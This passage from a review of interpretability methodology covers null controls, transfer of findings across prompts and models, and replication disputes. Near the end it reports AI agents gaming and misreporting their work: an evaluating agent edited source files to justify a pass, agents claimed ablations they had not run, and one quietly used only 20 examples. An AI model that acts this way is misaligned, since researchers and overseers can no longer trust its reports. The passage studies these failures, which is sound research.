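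The features themselves did differ between the random and trained models. In the random models, most responded to one or a few tokens, such as "Stark" in both "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, and some of these broader features still had accurate labels. An average label score does not reflect this difference because a label like "the token Stark" is easy to get right. Autoencoders may still learn something extra from trained models; Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual scores do not show it.

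### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One baseline had fixed random feature directions. Another had a fixed random encoder, the part that determines which inputs activate each feature. In a third, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. They summarise the comparison as follows:

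| Measure | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The reconstruction and editing figures come from the third baseline, whose directions are only partly random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature it is learning, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma 2 2B, the main model used, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With fully random directions, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to about 0.6. Learning the directions therefore matters, but the standard scores barely distinguish partly learned directions from fully learned ones.

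At one setting, even fully random directions detected concepts as well as the trained ones, with both scoring 0.70. This is the multiple-testing problem again. The test picks whichever of the autoencoder's 73,728 features best separates examples of a concept from other text, so some feature is likely to do well by chance.

Learned features have a clearer advantage in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), which compares an autoencoder with a random one of the same width on tasks such as matching biomedical terms. The learned features led by 0.10 to 0.13 on a ranking score that reaches 1 when the right match always comes first. Some of that lead may come from a flaw in the control, since 11% of the random features never fired on the sample used to calibrate them.

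### Aligning an algorithm with a random network

Intervention experiments still need null controls. In causal abstraction, researchers often train an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new variables that should correspond to the steps of a proposed algorithm. They swap these variables between runs and convert the result back into activations. The maps are usually linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them to be.

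*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can align perfectly with any network that performs the task. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, for any required output, each layer has an activation that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then compute the algorithm's variables from the information a layer keeps about the input and choose activations that lead to the right answer, so the map does the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

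In practice, the network doesn't have to be able to perform the task. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple IOI algorithm that checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and answers accordingly. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched the outputs of Pythia models with random weights 100% of the time. Linear maps scored close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

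This is a good reason to prefer linear maps here, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the choice formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Testing on new names is another useful safeguard. The learned map did poorly when the training and test sentences shared no names, which suggests it had relied on the particular names.

### How to build a null control

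A good control removes the thing a claim is about and leaves as much else as possible unchanged. Common choices are:

| Control | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Everything the network learned | The architecture and the input text |
| Random weights with trained embeddings | What the later layers learned | The architecture, the text and the token vectors |
| Shuffled labels | Which label goes with which example | The activations and the number of examples with each label |
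| Shuffled text | The order of the words | The network and the word counts |
| Random circuit of equal size | Which components the circuit includes | The network, the task and the number of components |

Control tasks for probes are a variant of shuffled labels.

The right control depends on the claim. Random weights would be a poor control for the 87% faithfulness of the IOI circuit. An untrained GPT-2 small and any circuit in it should both have an average logit difference near zero, so the gap between them would be tiny and almost any circuit would look faithful. A more informative control would be the faithfulness of many random sets of 26 heads drawn from the trained model, similar to Mahale's comparison of circuits with random sets of connections.

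Researchers can also shuffle activations as a control. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) studies a network that analyses particle collisions and represents each particle with 128 numbers. The control shuffles each number separately across particles, which preserves its range but destroys the combinations of numbers that represent real particles. As with Heap and colleagues' random transformers, standard autoencoder scores did not separate the real activations from the controls.

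The control also has to repeat any search that produced the finding. If researchers choose the best of 1,000 features and compare it with one random feature, the chosen feature will usually score higher even if all 1,000 are noise. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) therefore repeats the whole selection with shuffled labels, using the same shortlist sizes and thresholds. It requires at least eight distinct pairs of examples, since copying one pair many times adds no evidence.

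Controls may also need to match how often features fire, because a feature could otherwise look important merely because it fires more often. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selects autoencoder features on one part of the data and tests them on another, against controls that fire equally often.

A control can also be so strict that nothing can pass. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) examines a test of how much of a direction lies within a small set of dimensions associated with morality. In a Qwen model, the top 5% of random directions scored at least 0.92 out of 1, which left almost no room for a real finding to score higher. Two repairs to the test led to opposite conclusions. The refusal direction scored above the controls with one repair (0.20 against 0.10) and below them with the other (0.21 against 0.45–0.55).

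### When the untrained network gives the right answer

A positive result on a random network doesn't always count against the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made this point about images of handwritten digits in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The digit is the only thing in the picture, so a correct saliency map might highlight it whether or not the network has been trained.

They built tasks in which the correct maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. One task used pairs of pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both pictures in the random network but only the espresso in the trained one. Their evidence is mainly example maps, which Adebayo and colleagues warn can mislead, but the reasoning is sound because a comparison with a random network is most informative when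 training should change the map.

For language models, this means looking for features that a random network could not simply pass on from its input. A feature for the token "Stark" is a weak test because the token is already in the input. A feature that responds to sarcasm in many wordings would be a better test, especially if researchers check its label on wordings they did not use to choose it.

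Where both networks contain some of the same information, researchers can measure how much training adds. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in small groups of individual activation values, using a score where 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Random weights | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 |

For Qwen, the random network accounts for 0.108 of the 0.301 points above chance, or 36%, and for Mistral it accounts for 52%. The trained models clearly contain additional structure, but a comparison with chance alone would overstate how much of the score comes from training. The study used only one set of random weights per model, so it does not show how much these shares would vary with other sets.

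## Whether a finding transfers to other inputs and models

Even a finding that beats every control in the previous section comes from particular prompts and, usually, from one network. The seventh premise is that it also holds elsewhere, which can mean four different things:

- on new prompts for the same task
- on a wider range of text
- in other training runs or sizes of the same model
- in other families of models

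Transfer to other inputs and transfer to other models need separate evidence. A circuit might explain GPT-2 small's behaviour on every IOI prompt and still be missing from a second GPT-2 small trained from different starting weights.

Causal inference has a theory of when results carry over, which Joshi and colleagues recommend to interpretability researchers. A causal effect is transportable if researchers can work out its size in a new setting from experiments in the old one and observations of the new one, without repeating the experiment. In the simplest case, the two settings differ only in how common certain kinds of input are. Then

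*effect in the new setting = Σ (effect on inputs of kind z) × (share of kind z in the new setting)*

Suppose that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 4 on short prompts and by 1 on long ones. If 90% of the original prompts are short, the average effect is 3.7. In a new dataset with 20% short prompts, the average should be 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6.

This calculation assumes that prompt length is the only difference that matters, and that the effect on each kind of prompt stays the same. It works only if the original experiment included both kinds. For a different model, researchers also have to decide which of its components corresponds to the head they ablated.

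Joshi and colleagues argue that unexamined assumptions like these explain many failures of model editing, such as edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt.

### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

The original IOI prompts repeat only one of the two names. Wang and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small makes more mistakes when both are repeated, but tested only the whole model on such prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the circuit as well. One version of its prompts adds a statement about Mary's happiness just before the clause in which John gives away the drink, so that both names occur twice. Another mentions Mary a third time.

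If the circuit works by suppressing repeated names, it should do badly on these prompts. Nainani and colleagues measured the average logit difference on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Circuit | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model performed worse with each extra mention, as expected from the three-step account, but the circuit's performance barely dropped and was far better by the end than that of the model it was supposed to explain.

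Nainani and colleagues traced this to mean ablation. On the original prompts, the second "John" is the only repeat, so the circuit keeps the routes from that token to the duplicate token heads, and the test replaces the routes from other tokens with averages. On the new prompts, the averaged routes include those that would signal that "Mary" is repeated. The circuit therefore receives a signal only about "John", which is always the right name to suppress. The effect is visible in one S-inhibition head, which divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends to "John" more than twice as much in the isolated circuit.

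When the researchers restored 10 connections from the second "Mary", the circuit's logit difference fell to 77% of the model's. Restoring 20 connections on the prompts with three Marys brought it to 79%. They also repeated the original search on the new prompts, and the same heads had the largest effects.

The circuit reportedly generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, since the model seems to reuse all 26. The three-step explanation generalises less well. When both names are repeated, it doesn't specify which one to suppress, yet the model still favours the right name on average. Name order may partly explain this, since the model does better when "Mary" comes before "John", and one early head attends mainly to whichever name came first.

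Nainani and colleagues write that the model prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time when she is mentioned twice. Converting the average logit difference of 2.12 into a probability gives the same figure, but that probability is not the share of prompts on which the model prefers "Mary". Wang and colleagues counted similar prompts and found that the wrong name scored higher on 23.4% of them.

### Several mechanisms under one task name

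A circuit can also fail on new prompts because the model handles different examples of a task in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows that a faithfulness score can hide this. The researchers deliberately mixed two unrelated tasks for Llama 3.1 8B. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and has to say what box D contains. They searched for a circuit in each dataset and in an equal mixture of the two. On their scale, 1 means that the circuit matches the full model and 0 means that it does no better than a fully ablated one:

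| Where they searched | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Ninety-eight percent of the mixed circuit's connections also appear in at least one of the two separate circuits, so the search had largely merged them. Someone who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that one mechanism performs both tasks.

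The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. Among the IOI pairs, 3 transferred in both directions, 14 in only one, and 4 in neither. All nine pairs of sequence-copying variants transferred in both directions, which fits the finding of Bayat Makou and colleagues that circuits for copying share a mechanism.

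Transfer in one direction is ambiguous. A circuit for adding three numbers may contain everything needed to add two, so its success on the easier sums doesn't show that the mechanisms are identical. Failure in both directions is better evidence of separate mechanisms, but it was rare. Scores could still drop sharply. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

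As a remedy, the researchers propose recording which connections most affect the answer for each example, grouping examples with similar records, and then looking for one circuit per group. This separated unrelated tasks perfectly. It also kept apart most examples from the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, although the researchers supplied the number of groups in that test. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The method can therefore help find large differences within a dataset, but finding none would not show that the examples share a mechanism.

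### Simplified models on unfamiliar text

Explanations usually simplify the network, for example by keeping only the directions along which its activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such simplifications stay accurate on unfamiliar input.

Researchers trained small two-layer transformers to match brackets of 20 types nested up to ten deep. The models handled new bracket patterns almost perfectly and reached about 75% accuracy on deeper nesting than they had seen in training. The researchers then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer's attention head attends. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's,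 and it often failed where the original succeeded.

Another simplification would lead a researcher to overestimate how well the model copes with new input, whereas the first would lead them to underestimate it. The researchers made the head attend only to the bracket with the highest score instead of letting it spread its attention. The simplified version matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

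Similar gaps appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gap was largest for names that had occurred earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, which behaved like an induction head, left 75% of the model's correct predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java produced no such gap.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification discards some features because they matter little on familiar text and account for little of the variation in activations, even though the model relies on them for other inputs. They used models that are tiny by current standards, but they simplified only one head at a time, and simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

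### Autoencoder features as detectors on new data

Sparse autoencoders are also simplifications, and researchers at Google DeepMind found the same pattern in theirs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They had expected detectors built from a few autoencoder features to do better on new data than ordinary linear probes. If the features matched the concepts the model uses, a detector limited to a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

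The training set had 4,046 prompts, some containing jailbreaks, and the test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that the training set did not include. Harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capital letters, were added to make the task harder. The linear probe's AUROC was 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Further training of the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

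The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Compared with a probe on the activations themselves, the loss in performance was

- 0.0018 on test data like the training data
- 0.048 on the new data

The autoencoder had discarded information that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but mattered much more on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who checked the reconstruction only on familiar data would have missed this.

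The autoencoders had also helped the linear probe. The researchers had used the autoencoders' features to discover that only the harmless prompts in the original data contained questions, and they fixed this and other accidental differences before training any of the detectors. The team still made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority because of these results and similar ones elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) later described a wider move from ambitious reverse engineering towards work that researchers can measure on practical tasks.

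Sam Marks objected that the experiment did not test whether autoencoders find a model's concepts. Even a perfect autoencoder might not give better detectors, because a detector that uses few concepts need not generalise better than one that uses many. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers, replied that the decision was based on several failed applications and on known defects such as absorption, and that such a large gap still suggested the autoencoder had missed the right concepts. Marks's point seems right about this experiment, because "harmful" is a category people chose and the model may have no single feature for it. But anyone who wants to use autoencoder features as detectors needs them to work on such categories.

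### Later results on autoencoders and probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for autoencoder features, including when the test data differed from the training data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable and found that their performance varied drastically across new datasets.

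The clearest positive result comes from a detector of personal information that Goodfire built for the Japanese company Rakuten. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that probes on autoencoder features carried over from artificial training data to real data much better than other probes did. Goodfire has a commercial interest in such methods, but the result is relevant because it comes from actual use. Personal information may also suit autoencoders better than harmful intent does, since names and addresses appear in the text itself.

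The linear probe's near-perfect score does not reliably carry over to other datasets either. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for harmful prompts that were at least 98.8% accurate on data like their training data. Their accuracy was between 0% and 42% on HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests. One probe on Gemma 3 27B fell from 99.4% to 0% on HarmBench, classifying every harmful request there as harmless.

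The two findings can both be true. AUROC measures only how the scores are ranked, so it can stay high when all the scores drop below the alarm threshold. Smith and colleagues also trained on more varied and carefully cleaned data. Neither study supports a general claim that linear probes do or don't transfer.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) offers a possible explanation for both kinds of failure. It tests detectors on new combinations of familiar concepts. In a toy example, the training data pair the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Autoencoders failed on the missing pair even when trained with the correct feature values. Linear probes can also fail if there are more concepts than dimensions. Sparse coding, which runs a new search on each input for a few features that reproduce it, recovered the concepts. If this holds in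 language models, the problem may be the autoencoder's quick one-step method of choosing features rather than the idea of describing activations with a few features.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders may be a poor choice for acting on concepts researchers can already name, but are good at finding ones nobody had thought to look for. One example is the discovery that only the harmless prompts contained questions, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also expose such flaws.

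### Other training runs and sizes

Transfer between models is easiest to study in Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for IOI and three other simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*).

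Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance on the task stayed stable.

To see whether the algorithm had changed as well, the researchers measured how much each of its steps mattered. For the S-inhibition heads, for example, they calculated

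*effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads / effect of ablating every earlier head that could influence the name movers*

with both effects passing through the name movers. Scores of this kind were generally above 50%, and those for the heads that act directly on the answer were above 70%. They stayed fairly steady through training, and they were also high in the larger models. A claim about the algorithm therefore transferred better than a list of heads would have. But a score of 50% leaves room for other routes, and these could change without the researchers noticing.

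The algorithm also varied in its details. Unlike the larger models, the 160-million-parameter model does not use duplicate token heads. In GPT-2 small, two heads lower the correct name's score, but heads of the same type in Pythia help by lowering the repeated name's score. Name movers and S-inhibition heads appear in both families, which is a little evidence of transfer, but the same type of head can have opposite effects on the answer. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more ways of reaching an answer, may not show the same consistency.

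### What counts as the same mechanism

Head 6 in layer 4 of one model has no special relation to head 6 in layer 4 of another, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Anyone who says that two models have "the same" circuit needs another basis for comparison. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five:

- Function: the components do the same job.
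- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Position: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they occupy similar regions in the space of weights or activations.

Trott treats function as the minimum requirement for a finding to generalise, and the others as further respects in which it may or may not. Induction heads generalise in several of these respects. They occur in models of many sizes, form at similar times in training, tend to lie at similar depths, and work together with heads that attend to the previous token.

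Trott then tested development and position on a simpler component, a head that attends to the token immediately before the current one. For a text of *n* tokens, where *A(i, j)* is the attention from token *i* to token *j*, a head's score is

*[A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)*

Trott's experiment covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each. Trott selected each run's highest-scoring head at 16 points in training. In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed such heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

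The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 under some seeds and layer 4 under others, and the layers varied more between model sizes. A paper that located the head in layer 3 would have been right that such a head exists but wrong about its layer in some other runs of the same model.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the experiment doesn't establish that the heads serve the same function. All the models also had the same training data. Trott chose this easy case, reasoning that if findings did not generalise here, they would be unlikely to generalise in harder cases.

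Trott argues that even if automated tools could search each new model for its circuits, researchers would still need a vocabulary for comparing the results. This is a reply to the objection that such tools will soon make transfer unimportant. Without some idea of which differences between models matter, researchers would also have to repeat the search after every update, and could not say anything about a model they lacked access to.

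### Claims from a single model

Many useful studies examine only one model, which is fine if the claim is about that model. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data. A paper that tests one instance should name it, list the prompts and interventions used, and claim no more than those tests support.

If the researchers expect the finding to hold more widely, they should say for which models, in which of Trott's five respects, and why. The claim "Language models identify indirect objects this way" leaves all three unclear. "Other transformers trained on English text will have heads that copy names, though not in the same layers" is a prediction that others can test. The researchers can begin testing it themselves if versions of the model from other seeds or training stages are available, as they are for Pythia.

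A suitable statement of the IOI finding would be that in GPT-2 small, on prompts from 15 templates that repeat one name, 26 attention heads recover 87% of the logit difference under mean ablation with the MLP layers left in place. The statement should include that the researchers have taken only a preliminary look at one larger model and have not tested other training runs or model families. It should also limit the 87% figure to prompts with a single repeated name, because the same calculation gives 259% on the prompts with three Marys.

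## What happened when results were replicated

Nainani and colleagues found the weakness in the IOI circuit's score by going back to a published result and trying it on new prompts. Replication can mean that, or something more basic:

- Rerunning the code: researchers run the original program on the original data and compare the numbers.
- Repeating the study from its description: they write new code from what the paper reports.
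- Testing the claim in another way: they use different inputs, another intervention, another model or a rival explanation.

A successful rerun shows that the reported numbers came from the released code, but it also repeats any mistakes in that code. Some code doesn't run at all, like the search objective that crashed every time in Mahale's study. Writing new code takes longer, but researchers then have to make every choice that the paper left out. Miller and colleagues reimplemented earlier experiments for their study of faithfulness scores. Researchers usually need a new test to find out whether the units are real, the labels are right and no rival explanation fits as well.

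### Two explanations of the same small network

The best-known dispute in the field concerns networks that learn group operations. The main example is the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network with only one hidden layer receives two rearrangements, *a* and *b*, and has to name the single rearrangement, *ab*, that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks do this by multiplying matrices. A representation *ρ* assigns a matrix to every rearrangement so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

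1. Convert the inputs to *ρ(a)* and *ρ(b)*.
2. Multiply them to get *ρ(ab)*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of *ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)*, where *c⁻¹* undoes *c*. The trace is highest when *c* is the right answer.

The researchers had four kinds of evidence. The traces for two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The same two representations accounted for almost all the input weights. After choosing suitable axes, they could read the matrix *ρ(ab)* out of the hidden layer with almost no error. When they ablated the part of the activations corresponding to the larger of the two matrices, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

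Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons take only a few distinct values, each shared by a family of rearrangements called a coset. One coset contains every rearrangement that moves object 1 to position 5.

Their example of a neuron shows how this could work. Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 1 to position *j*, and the second moves whatever is in position *k* to position 5. The neuron's input is

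*(6 − 2j) + (2k − 6) = 2(k − j)*

This is zero exactly when *j = k*, which means that object 1 ends up in position 5. If the neuron is active, the network can rule out that outcome. The neuron's nonlinear function turns negative inputs into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to cover those cases. Together, 25 such tests, one for each pairing of object and position, identify the answer.

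Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects. In 126 of the networks, removing the neurons that did not follow the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. The researchers also replaced the neurons' nonlinear function with the absolute value, which should let one neuron do what otherwise takes two. The loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict.

They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account too. The logits are the clearest case. For the four-by-four matrices that the first network mainly used,

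*trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) = (number of objects that ab and c put in the same position) − 1*

A network that multiplies matrices and one that counts matching positions would produce the same pattern of logits. But Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. Chughtai and colleagues had recovered the product from the activations. Like a probe result, this shows only that the product can be decoded, not that the network multiplied matrices to produce it.

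### How a third study reconciled them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly. The contribution of one input *g* to a neuron has the form

*f(g) = uᵀρ(g)v*

where *u* and *v* are fixed vectors. With four objects instead of five, the possible values of *v* in one network were the corners of a tetrahedron. Each rearrangement of the objects rotates or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners land on corners. The function is therefore a mixture of matrix entries, as in the first account, but it can take at most four values, as in the second. The researchers proved that any function with both properties must have this form.

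The two accounts had seemed contradictory because of an unstated assumption that correctly describing each neuron also explains how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the nonlinear functions multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had not explained why the network learned particular values for each coset, when many other values would also cancel in the right cases. According to Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, the network needs neurons for every pair of vectors in a set like the corners of a tetrahedron, and the sum over these neurons is largest at the right answer.

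This also explained why networks in the first paper had learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so the two representations need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then used each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for 100 trained networks. A program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how far the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one. It also calculates a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. Whenever the margin exceeds that limit, the real network must answer correctly.

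Proofs based on the researchers' explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. For most of the other networks, the proofs guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks differed from the explanation in specific ways, and the researchers claim to understand only about half of the 100. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of the networks. This is some evidence against that account, but the bound could also be zero because the proof was cruder than necessary.

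They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction as before. This was in effect a null control, and it showed that the original results were only weak evidence for the coset account.

The dispute seems to stem only partly from differences in experimental method, the cause Lan and colleagues give. The second team copied the first team's setup, and much of the disagreement was over what the same observations implied, which rerunning either team's code could not have settled.

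### Anthropic's features in an open model

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that turning these features up or down (steering) changed what the model wrote. Outsiders can't rerun the study because the model is not public. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) instead tests the same claims on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer.

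The researchers reproduced the basic results. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on a passage about coffee in English, German and Japanese. It fired more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. More abstract features, such as one for regret and sadness, also behaved as labelled.

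Other labels were wrong. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature had a consistent effect, so the mistake was in its label. Similarly, a feature labelled "Morocco" fired on "morsel" and "morals".

Labels also did not reliably distinguish between similar features. Layer 18 had five features with coffee in their labels. For each, the researchers chose ten terms that fitted its label particularly well, such as "WiFi" for café culture. The matching feature responded more strongly than the other four in only two of the five cases.

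Steering was sensitive to its strength. Turning up a tennis feature a little changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it took twice that strength to get tennis. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at a strength of 5 but tea at 6. Steering worked best in the middle layers and tended to make the output chaotic in early layers.

The evidence that such failures exist is good, but the study doesn't show how common they are. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They also fixed one random seed for text generation, so a switch from tennis to soccer could partly reflect chance. The results can't be applied directly to Claude, because both the model and the labelling tool were different, and Anthropic's largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. The researchers reply that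 a few easily found failures are already a concern for anyone who wants to use steering for safety. That is reasonable for a method of control, which has to work nearly every time, but a claim that many features are interpretable could still be true if some labels were bad.

### AI agents that repeat interpretability studies

Checking results by hand is slow. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a system in which AI agents do much of the checking. They tried it on 30 projects: ten in which other agents had tried to replicate published studies, ten in which agents had worked on open questions, and ten with code written by people.

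One agent checks whether the plan, code, results and conclusions are consistent with each other. Another runs the code, and another repeats the experiment without seeing the original report, so it can't copy the expected answer. A separate agent compares the two sets of results. The system also tests whether the findings help predict what happens with new data or another model.

| Problem | How often it occurred |
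|---|---|
| At least one reproducibility failure | Over 90% of projects |
| At least one coherence failure | 80% of projects |
| Failed check of whether the code runs and is well implemented | 60% of checks |
| Failed check of internal consistency | 27.3% of checks |
| Code that departs from the plan | 23.3% of projects |
| Conclusion without enough justification | 23.3% of projects |
| Effect size too weak or unreliable | 6.7% of projects |

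The figure of over 90% does not mean that over 90% of the conclusions were wrong. Many failures were missing packages or programming errors, some of which the original agents had fixed a few lines later. The scoring was also strict. The researchers ran each evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if it failed once. If an evaluator wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, this rule would raise the rate to

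*1 − 0.95³ = 14%*

In a more informative case, an agent trying to replicate a study of how GPT-2 predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's logits and the model's. MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment and got 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, while MechEvalAgent followed the instructions and used the whole dataset. Rerunning the original code would have given 0.66 again and left the shortcut unnoticed. The higher score doesn't make the original claim look worse, but it shows that the reported correlation didn't cover the whole dataset, as a reader would assume it did.

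In another project, an agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" an IOI circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The human-written projects had problems too. One paper on removing concepts from language models reported probing experiments and robustness tests, but the code for them was missing.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, plus 51 others. Some of the extra ones were complaints about repetitive code that the humans considered acceptable. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each project. They rated the system's judgments above 4.7 out of 5, but independent reviewers might have rated them lower. In early runs, the evaluating agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, so the researchers restricted its access.

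The humans caught some mistakes that the system missed. In one project, the report presented a neuron's effect as an average over all the tasks, but the figure came from a single translation task. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier account of the system, describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they hadn't.

### Why matching a published explanation is a weak test

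Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an interpretability agent by checking whether it reached the published explanations of six circuits, including two for IOI. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received each circuit's components and designed its own experiments to work out what they do. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

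The agent appeared competitive with the human experts, but this may not mean it can do their research. Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised the findings on at least one task, and could guess others from superficial cues. The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass did about as well. Comparing only the final descriptions can't show whether the agent's experiments contributed anything.

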